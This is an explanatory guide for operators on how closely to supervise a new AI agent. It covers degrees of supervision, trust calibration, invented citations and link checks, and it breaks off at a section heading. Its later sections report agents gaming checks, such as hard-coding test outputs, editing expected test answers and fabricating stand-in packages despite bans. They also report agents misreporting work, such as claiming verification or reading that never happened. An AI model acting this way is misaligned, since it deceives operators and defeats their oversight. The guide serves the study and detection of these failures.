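# Supervising a newly deployed AI agent: what its first runs can show and when to let it work unsupervised

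## What does an operator decide when a new agent starts work?

When an AI agent starts on a new kind of work, its operator has to decide how closely to watch it and what evidence would justify watching it less. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to browse the web, run code, edit files or send messages over several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. The operator is the person or team who gives the agent its task, supervises it and is responsible for the result.

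Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition of the term. Large developers also define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition specifies how much supervision an agent needs. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

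### An invented example

Suppose that a policy team uses an agent to prepare research briefs. The team and the agent are invented. Each week the agent collects published sources, writes a brief with references and files it in a shared database. It can also edit the records in that database. The team supervises 40 runs, with these results:

- 4 briefs contain an invented link, a web address that the agent made up
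- 1 brief includes a statement that the agent read a paper which it never opened
- 2 runs stall at a login page and produce no brief
- no run makes a wrong edit to the database

The seven faults fall in seven different runs, which leaves 33 in which the team found nothing wrong.

A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from the instruction to the final report. The trial period is the set of supervised runs before any decision about unsupervised work. A task type is a group of tasks similar enough that results on some are evidence about the others. Housing briefs and transport briefs may well be one task type if they use similar sources. Editing database records is a different type, even though the same agent may write briefs and edit records in one run.

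The trajectory is the full record of a run: the agent's steps, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and its messages. An engineering guide by Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The policy team needs to check both. To catch the paper that the agent never opened, somebody has to search the trajectory for a step that opens it, and to catch a wrong edit, they have to look at the record it edited.

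An invented link is a silent failure because the brief looks correct and nothing triggers a warning. A stall is easier to notice because no brief arrives. Four invented links in 40 runs also suggest a characteristic failure, a kind of error that this agent makes repeatedly on this type of task. A clean run is one in which review found no failure. It may still contain one, for example if the reviewer opened only half the links. The failure rate is the probability that a run contains a failure of a stated kind. The team estimates a rate of 4 in 40, or 10%, for invented links, but with only 40 runs the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

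### Four degrees of supervision

Operators usually supervise in one of four ways, which differ in when the operator looks.

| Degree of supervision | What the operator does | In the research-brief example | What can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses every tool call before it takes effect | Allows each search, page visit and record edit | Faults that show only in the finished text |
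| Approving each result | Reviews the output before anyone uses it | Reads the brief and opens its links before it goes into the database | Edits that took effect during the run |
| Watching with the power to interrupt | Follows the run as it happens and can stop it | Sees the agent stuck at a login page and steps in | Faults that look like normal work at the time |
| Checking a sample afterwards | Reviews some runs after the event | Picks some of the filed briefs at random and checks every reference | Faults in the runs outside the sample |

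A spot check is a full review that the operator gives a randomly chosen run after routine supervision has ended.

The options in the table catch different errors, so they don't run neatly from strict to lax. An operator who approves each action can miss a fake web address in a reference list, because the step that writes the list looks the same whether or not the address is real. An operator who approves results will find the bad address by clicking on it, but reviews the work too late to stop the agent from changing a record halfway through the task. The policy team could combine the two by approving every database edit in advance and reading every brief before it goes in.

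Graded scales like this are older than AI agents. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), they began with a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity log and use an emergency off switch. The paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless.

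*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar scale for use inside the oil company ExxonMobil, with the levels "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At "eyes on", the agent acts, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. The first three degrees in the table all fit this level. At "mind on", people set goals and limits beforehand and no longer supervise the steps. An operator who only checks a sample is at this level. The scheme depends heavily on whether actions can be reversed. A colleague can undo a coding agent's commit to a source-control repository, but not the control commands an agent sends to a chemical process. Similarly, an edit to a database is less serious if the database has a full version history.

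Zheng and colleagues argue that what an agent can do and what it may do are separate questions. Organisations already treat staff this way, since an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. In their procedure, reviewers first assess capability, which sets a ceiling on the agent's permission. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level, and if no higher level passes, they assign "hands on", the lowest. An application that is too risky even at that level needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues describe a data engineering agent, already in use, which reviewers rated high on capability but deliberately held to a lower level of permission. An impressive first week is therefore evidence about capability, but permission also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would answer for it.

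### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the "agent" may be a machine or a person. Reliance is behaviour. A team member who files the agent's brief without opening its links is relying on the agent, whether or not she trusts it. Trustworthiness is how dependably the agent does the task in question.

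Any of these can change without the others. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, but workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own skill affect whether each leads to the next. An operator with six briefs due by noon may rely on an agent she distrusts, while one who trusts the agent may still write the brief by hand because setting up the run takes longer.

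Parasuraman and Riley (1997) describe two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. According to Lee and See, trust that exceeds what the system can do (over-trust) may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust, or under-trust) may lead to disuse. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is. They also say trust should have good resolution, meaning that it changes as much as capability does. An operator who feels about equally sure of an agent that fails once in ten runs and one that fails once in a thousand has poor resolution.

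The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a standard case of over-trust. On 10 June 1995 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought they were. Nobody was hurt. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board estimated the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million and listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. Lee and See add that the navigation system had malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours while the crew failed to intervene.

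Under-trust costs money too, though sources seldom say how much. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which under-trust could cost students a small amount. The students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. After each judgement, they saw a computer aid's verdict. At the end they could earn $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count. Even among students who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

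### Agreement is a poor measure

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers commonly measure calibrated trust by counting how often people agree with a system and follow its advice. Agreement alone shows that people relied on the system, but not whether that reliance was deserved.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic, which argues in the post for fewer such requests, presents this as a sign that approval can become a habit, but it acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe and routine commands. The rate would be about as high whether users were carefully checking mostly harmless requests or had stopped reading them.

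An operator can measure how often she errs when the agent is wrong and how often she errs when it is right. Dzindolet and colleagues did this in a version of the soldier experiment where participants saw the aid's verdict before making their own judgement. Participants' probability of error, derived from signal detection theory, was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, so they were about twice as likely to follow a wrong verdict as to overrule a right one. This held whether the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. When students had made their own judgement before seeing the verdict, they had tended towards disuse of the aid, so it may also matter when an operator sees the agent's verdict.

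Two reviewers can have the same agreement rate but differ in how much faulty work they accept and how much sound work they reject. The agent finished 38 briefs, of which 5 were faulty. Suppose one reviewer sends back exactly those 5, and a second sends back 5 sound briefs instead. Both accept 33 of 38, an agreement rate of 87%. The first makes no errors, but the second accepts all 5 faulty briefs and rejects 5 of the 33 sound ones, or 15%.

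To calculate these rates, the team needs to know which briefs were faulty, and a reviewer cannot count the faulty briefs she missed. For at least part of the trial period, a second person would need to open every link and read the trajectory without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. With only 5 faulty briefs, the first rate will also be rough.

Benk and Sokol raise another objection, which better counting does not answer. Calibration requires a right answer to judge the system against, and many decisions have none. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool for a route. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the storm and is injured. The advice was accurate, but we can tell little about whether the choice was good from how much the hiker trusted it, because the length of the path was only one of the things at stake. Benk and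 Sokol accept that calibration works for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and possible states are known, but object that researchers have applied it far more widely. Other researchers have answered that the idea only needs a stricter formal basis in statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol reply that such a basis assumes known goals and a settled problem, and that these assumptions are what is in doubt.

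For an operator, the objection is strong but covers only part of the work. A person can look up whether a link exists, whether the agent opened a paper and whether a database edit was correct, so the team can measure error rates on these questions. Somebody who knows the subject still needs to read the brief to judge whether it dealt with the question the team ought to have been asking, even if the agent scores highly on links.

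### Trust in an agent on a task type

Trust in a model, the trained system that generates the agent's text and choices, is too broad. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely trust follows the abilities of particular functions instead of the whole system, and they expect more specific trust to be more accurate. Zheng and colleagues want reviewers to examine the model together with its harness, the software that gives it instructions and carries out its tool calls, and the constraints on both.

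Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a chatbot they built to monitor its users' trust. It estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags over-trust or under-trust when the two differ by more than a set threshold. After 144 logged steps across hiring, financial and legal scenarios, they listed as one of the design's faults that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. A policy team that chose its agent by a benchmark score would be making the same mistake, because the score might reflect real ability without indicating whether the agent invents links.

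The operator is deciding whether to trust a particular model with particular instructions and tools on a particular kind of input. If the team moves to a newer model, rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or points the agent at sources in another language, the 40 runs come from a combination it no longer uses. Some of the record will probably still apply, but the team would have to test how much.

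The degree of supervision also matters because it changes what the operator needs to know. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same software patch. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, it needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will catch it if it does not. If the agent commits the patch without review, the severity of a failure and the agent's consistency matter most, because nobody will notice a subtle fault until the software breaks and the agent will make the next such decision alone. Similarly, a colleague who checks a brief can deal with an invented link in a few minutes, but if the brief goes straight into the database, the link may turn up in other people's work.

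The policy team therefore has at least two permissions to consider. It has seen seven failures in writing and filing briefs over 40 runs, five of them silent. It has seen no failures in editing records, but a wrong edit would change entries that other people use. The team should also count how many edits the agent made before it concludes much from the lack of failures.

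## Why do agents invent sources, and how can an operator catch it?

Four of the seven faults in the policy team's trial were invented links. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each likely to follow what came before. Web addresses follow strong patterns. The address of a government report often starts with the department's domain, followed by a publications folder, a year and some words from the title. A model can complete that pattern for a report that doesn't exist, because producing a likely address does not involve looking it up.

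An agent can invent a source without searching, or it can search and then make a mistake while combining the pages it found. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of how models cite with web access switched off. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% between models, and was 35.3% among the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate but answered only about half the time. An agent with a search tool should do better, but it is in the same position as these models when its search fails or when it writes a reference without searching.

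*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer models, again offline. The newer models cited far more, so they fabricated more references per answer in all four pairs, but the fabricated share of references rose clearly in only two. The paper conjectures that training with search tools gives models a habit of citing papers and links, which continues when the tools are missing.

Errors after a search are common too. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source deep research systems, in which several agents search the web, pass notes to each other and write a long report with citations. They compared sampled sentences with the material each agent had received. Agents that summarised a single page got 1% to 15% of sentences wrong. Agents that wrote research notes from several pages got 47% to 71% wrong, counting missing citations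 as well as unsupported statements. In two of the systems, weaker models did the early work, so the number of pages may not be the only cause.

It is less certain whether the same process produces false web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suggest in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that an agent combining many pages may blend parts of their addresses into a new one, but they say they cannot verify this without access to the systems' internal design.

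### Testing links against the web and its archive

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research queries in Chinese and English, with answers that other researchers had already collected from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed the 23,269 links produced by ten of these systems, which came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these questions to three models with web search and collected 168,021 links.

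A program requested each link and counted it as non-resolving if the connection failed, the request timed out or the site returned any error except 403, which sites often send to automated visitors even though the page exists. The program then looked up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages. A link with an archived copy was classed as stale, meaning the page had existed and gone offline. A link with no archived copy was classed as hallucinated, meaning the page had probably never existed.

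The table gives the DRBench results from Rao and colleagues as percentages of each system's links. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of links.

| System | Hallucinated | Stale | Non-resolving (both together) | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0 (1.7–4.4) | 4.8 | 7.8 (5.8–10.0) | 641 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2 (2.4–4.1) | 5.2 | 8.5 (7.1–9.7) | 1,735 |
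| OpenAI Deep Research | 3.5 (3.0–4.1) | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.1–11.0) | 4,121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6 (3.7–5.4) | 0.8 | 5.4 (4.5–6.3) | 2,433 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8 (3.8–5.9) | 1.1 | 5.9 (4.8–7.1) | 1,609 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4 (3.0–7.7) | 0.0 | 5.4 (3.0–7.7) | 336 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4 (4.7–10.5) | 0.0 | 7.4 (4.4–10.5) | 296 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 8.7 (6.0–11.4) | 0.0 | 8.7 (6.0–11.4) | 402 |
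| GPT-4o with search | 8.8 (6.2–11.6) | 0.0 | 8.8 (5.9–11.6) | 387 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3 (12.7–13.9) | 5.2 | 18.5 (17.8–19.2) | 11,309 |

Gemini's deep research agent is clearly the worst, but many of the other intervals overlap. Together, the two deep research agents have a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. However, Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links, and OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight simpler systems. An operator therefore can't predict an agent's rate from its product type.

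The archive test can also label a real page as hallucinated if the archive never copied it. Rao and colleagues call their hallucinated rates lower bounds, mainly because they left out blocked and ambiguous links, but this error raises the rates. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, applied a similar test to links in conversations that chatbot users had donated. On ChatGPT, the test labeled 2.0% of the cited links that came from the search tool as hallucinated, against 1.0% of those that did not. A page that a search engine returned probably existed at some point, so some of the links labeled hallucinated are likely to be real pages without an archived copy.

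### What dead links show about an agent

Systems differ in whether their non-resolving links are stale or hallucinated. Every non-resolving link from the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 systems was hallucinated, though each system had only about 18 to 35 of them. For OpenAI Deep Research, 65% of the non-resolving links were stale. Rao and colleagues interpret stale links as a sign that a system searched the web using a partly outdated index. But a model can also produce a stale link without searching. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that gave the address of a government page from its training data after the site had closed.

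The policy team can look up its dead links in the archive. If the archive has copies, the pages have gone offline and the team can cite the copies. If it has none, the agent is probably making up addresses, and the team should limit it to citing pages that its tools returned in the same run.

The share of links that don't resolve can vary sharply by subject. On ExpertQA, 4.0% (2.7–5.3) of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics did not resolve, against 17.4% (16.8–18.1) in healthcare and medicine. The rate in healthcare and medicine was 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did much worse in classical studies, at 13.8%, where Claude's rate was 7.1%. These figures include stale links, and Rao and colleagues took the links from the search tools' output, so the differences do not show that models invent more in one field than another. Medical sites may simply move and remove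 pages more often.

If the policy team moves from housing to public health, it can't assume that its earlier rate of 4 faulty briefs in 40 will hold. The team should treat health briefs as a new task type, supervise a fresh set of runs and count dead links separately. It should also record the number of links in each brief, because a brief with twice as many references has more chances to contain a bad one.

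### Newer systems

Most of the systems Rao and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 prompts to models released in 2026. Of the cited links that came from search results, the test labelled 1 of 526 (0.2%) as hallucinated for GPT-5.3, 5 of 4,364 (0.1%) for Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 (1.8%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were chat answers with four to eight links on average, an easier task than writing a long report.

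In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a deep research task. For the 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, between 94% and 100% of links opened. Invented links therefore seem rarer than they were, but even a low rate matters in a long document. If 1% of links are invented, independently of one another, a brief with 20 links has about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

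### Does the page exist?

An operator can check whether a cited page exists, whether the agent opened it during the run and whether it supports the claim. The first check is the easiest to automate. A script can request every link, look up any that fail in a web archive and pass blocked pages to a person to open in a browser.

If a reference has no link, the team can search for it in bibliographic indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which *HALLMARK* (2026) lists among the tools for automated checkers. The title, authors and identifier all have to match the same record. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes an invented survey paper whose identifier belonged to a different, real paper. Web pages had repeated the invented reference, so a search engine found it and some automated checkers accepted it.

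A source can be real even if an index doesn't list it. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a checking agent couldn't find a court decision in a legal database or on Google Scholar, but it did find a federal court filing that quoted the citation. The agent correctly concluded that the failed searches did not show that the decision was fake.

The check's main weakness is that it passes any live page, even one on an unrelated topic. Some sites also return a normal-looking page for addresses that don't exist.

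### Did the agent open it in this run?

This check compares the reference list with the trajectory. *Wayfinder* (2026) describes a system that accepts a citation only if the document's identifier appears in the output of one of the agent's tools, which automatically removes invented citations. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses a similar rule to grade web agents, checking that the sources they cite appear in their browsing history. A script for this check has to match different forms of the same address, such as those with and without a trailing slash or tracking code.

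Checking that a cited link appeared in the agent's search results is a weaker test than checking that the agent opened it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how often five systems opened the links they cited, and found that all five cited mostly from search results, which may show only a sentence or two of a page. The policy team should flag links the agent cited but never opened for a closer look. It should also flag any brief that says the agent read a source when the trajectory doesn't show this, because the agent has misreported its own work.

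An agent may open a page without using all of it. In one of the five systems, a separate model reads the page and passes on selected extracts, so the agent never sees the rest. The check is also impossible when the product hides its steps, as Gemini Deep Research does.

### Does the page support the claim?

Someone then has to read the cited page. *CompareDR* (2026) provides a useful scale with four grades: the source supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it, or gives too little information to judge. A source that supports only half of a sentence counts as partial support, and the reviewer has to compare conditions, dates and denominators as well as the general point.

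Agents are much worse at citing pages that support their claims than at citing pages that exist. Onweller and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether each cited page backed the facts attributed to it. Across the 11 commercial models, the share that passed ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, although more than 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing longer searches, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The scoring was strict. The judge marked uncertain cases as failures, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may involve sentences the citation was not intended to cover.

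Other studies also find many unsupported citations, but the share depends on how strictly researchers define support. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search engines and deep research agents. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 biomedical citations to papers that exist. Of these, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the wrong-paper share at 11%. Even at 11%, a brief with 20 references would contain about two wrong papers. If the policy team checked only that the links worked, many of its 33 clean runs may contain wrong papers.

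Agents can misreport papers even when they have been given the right ones. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems received papers and reported how closely each matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims of a near match. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct claims. A second pass by a model can therefore catch errors, but it still misses some.

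Sometimes a claim is sound but its citation is in the wrong place. Amani and colleagues found that the link directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Other links in the answer, or search results that the answer never cited, supported many of the rest. A reviewer can quickly fix a misplaced citation but has to remove an unsupported statement. Precise figures are a sensible place to start checking, since Hirsch and colleagues found that the system with the smallest model repeatedly attached made-up statistics to real sources.

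Checking that every cited source supports its claim still misses some problems. A source may be wrong, and claims without citations don't get checked. Venkit and colleagues found that deep research agents gave very one-sided answers to debate questions, and a reviewer working through the reference list would not notice this.

### Letting the agent check its own links

Rao and colleagues also built a link-checking tool called *urlhealth* and gave it to three models. While answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions, the models could use it to test their links and replace the bad ones. The share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

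These results are less complete than they look. The tool counts a link as broken only if the site reports that the page is missing, and it puts most other failures in an "unknown" category, which held 10% to 20% of links. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unknown links from their earlier ExpertQA run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share also applies here, another 1% to 2% of all links were dead, which is more than the share the tool had confirmed as dead. The breakdown of results also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%. The benefit depends on the model, since a smaller one kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

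The experiment did not test whether the replacement links supported the claims. An agent that swaps a dead link for a live page on the same topic will pass the existence check and may make the fault harder to find. The policy team could give its agent the tool to reduce dead links, but the team should still run its own check on the finished brief and use the time saved to read the cited pages.

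## How do agents cut corners while the result looks right?

An agent cuts corners when it meets the visible check without doing the intended work. The visible check is whatever the agent can tell someone will look at, such as a test suite, a score or a document with every heading filled in. For example, the agent might replace a dead link with any live page on the same topic.

Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking. Developers train many models with a numerical reward, and a model can sometimes raise the reward without doing what the developers wanted. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) defines reward hacking as finding ways to pass evaluation checks without completing the intended task. A model can do this without intending to deceive. Researchers use the term for both faked results and programs that happen to work only on the test cases.

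In the one clear case from the policy team's trial, the agent wrote in a brief that it had read a paper it never opened. This made the brief look better researched than it was.

### Why the check and the task come apart

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that a grader scored highly. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another model. If writing a convincing summary earns the same score as finishing the work, training strengthens both behaviors.

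Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest two ways that training could lead agents to claim work they haven't done. Graders may not have been able to tell finished tasks from tasks that only looked finished, so a report that admitted a gap might have scored lower than one that hid it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did what it reported. Training would then never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer or more tedious jobs. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

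A check that the agent uses while it works can have the same effect. A coding agent that runs a test suite after every change will keep the changes that pass. If the tests cover only part of what the operator wants, they won't reveal the agent's mistakes in the rest.

### Hard-coded answers and altered tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap between test results and working software can be. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked each feature alone and could be run as often as the agent liked. A second set, the held-out tests, stayed hidden from the agent and checked the same features in combination, without adding any requirement. The gap is the share of visible tests passed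 minus the share of held-out tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out results was 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger tasks had wider gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though the fit was loose (R² of 0.21).

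In the most blatant case, an agent was supposed to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored answer, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software around the agent selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

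Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests because its parts did not share information. Less capable models also had larger gaps between visible and held-out pass rates, so the gap partly reflects lack of skill, and "reward hacking" is a misleading name for some of it. The operator still receives software that passes its tests and doesn't work. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points.

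An agent can also change the test. Matter describes a setup agent that needed a secret key to pass a security check. It searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a replacement package that returned the invented key, and it edited the test's expected answer to match.

### Stand-ins for missing components

An agent that sets up a program often has to install packages written by other people. Matter, in a project report at Uppsala University, tested what agents do when they can't get one of these packages. In one example, the package was on a company server that the agent could not reach. The honest response was to report that the setup was impossible. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or altered the tests, so Matter counted every passing run as fabrication.

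Matter first tested two existing setup agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, and both usually produced a stand-in and reported success. In a controlled experiment, SetupX with the model Qwen3.5 Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so. When the prompt explicitly prohibited this and told the agent to report that the environment could not be configured, it still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, a reduction unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). The same rule had less effect in the repository's documentation, in a file that many agents never opened. The agent fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs with the rule there, compared with 24 of 24 with neutral text.

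Some agents mentioned the rule and broke it anyway. One agent quoted the prohibition in its log and concluded that it ought to report a failure. It then described the stand-in as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and wrote it. Matter notes that such logs show what an agent wrote before acting, which may not be why it acted.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test several countermeasures separately. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent cheated.

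| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with an added ban on stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the added ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A ban on stand-ins and an order to stop, in the main instructions | 3 | 0 |
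| The same ban and order, the reporting tool, and an automatic end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

The general policy mentioned "mock or fake data" but not replacement packages. Naming the forbidden act made a large difference once the agent also had a way to report the problem. Without the reporting tool, the direct ban stopped most of Qwen's cheating, but its other 13 runs continued until they hit the 60-step limit.

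The strongest combination did not transfer easily to Repo2Run. Agents still cheated in all 16 runs when Matter added the combination to the existing interface, and in 13 when reporting became a proper tool call. The number fell to zero only after Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which stressed passing the tests, and removed a reminder after every step to pass them. Matter made both changes together, so either could have been responsible. The experiments also covered only two models and two unobtainable packages.

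For the policy team, the nearest equivalent is a paywalled report. The agent might summarise a news story about the report but cite the report itself. The team should explicitly forbid this substitution and give the agent a section of the brief for listing sources it couldn't open. It should also drop any fixed quota of references, which would encourage the agent to cite sources it hasn't read.

### Shortcuts that agents recognise

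The agents in Matter's main experiments had no honest way to pass. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, made the shortcut optional. They asked seven agents to write programs that predict values from a table of data and to improve the score on a public test set. Each of three tasks contained a shortcut that raised this score but failed on a held-out set:

- The same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so the agent could look up past values instead of predicting them.
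- The training data contained near copies of the test rows, with the same answers.
- The labels were random coin flips, so the honest answer was that there was nothing to predict.

Two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking on average. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, it was 82.5% and 72.5% on the first two tasks and 16.3% on the coin flips. In half the runs, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. The rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% without the warning to 37.8% with it.

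The researchers also had a model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges classified as reward hacking. In 59.3% of these, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 16.6%, it explicitly treated the method as invalid or questionable but submitted the result anyway. A broader figure of 92.4% includes runs where the agent expressed only general concern about overfitting, which means fitting the test data too closely to work elsewhere.

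The 57.1% does not measure deliberate cheating alone. Half the prompts asked only for the best score, and the judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that fitted the public test too well. An agent using a common statistical method could fall into the first trap without noticing. The runs with a warning are better evidence that agents take shortcuts they have been told to avoid.

The warning also changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In matched pairs of runs where the agent hacked both with and without the warning, agents explicitly questioned the method in 26.5% of runs with the warning and 9.7% without it. An operator who reads the agent's notes will sometimes find the problem described there, although most of these notes did not clearly state that the method was invalid.

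### Verification that never happened

An agent may also skip a check and report that it passed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had received full marks on five benchmarks. In one run, the agent needed a fact from an online list of artworks, but the page it fetched returned only an introductory fragment. The agent said that the article stated the answer directly, added a gallery number that was not in the text, and said "I've got everything verified now". Luo and colleagues classed the pass as unearned but not as reward hacking, because they had no evidence that the agent was exploiting a weakness in the grading.

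Sometimes an agent runs a check that can't support its conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. A reviewer who only looked for a verification step in the trajectory would have missed the problem.

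### Final reports that claim work not done

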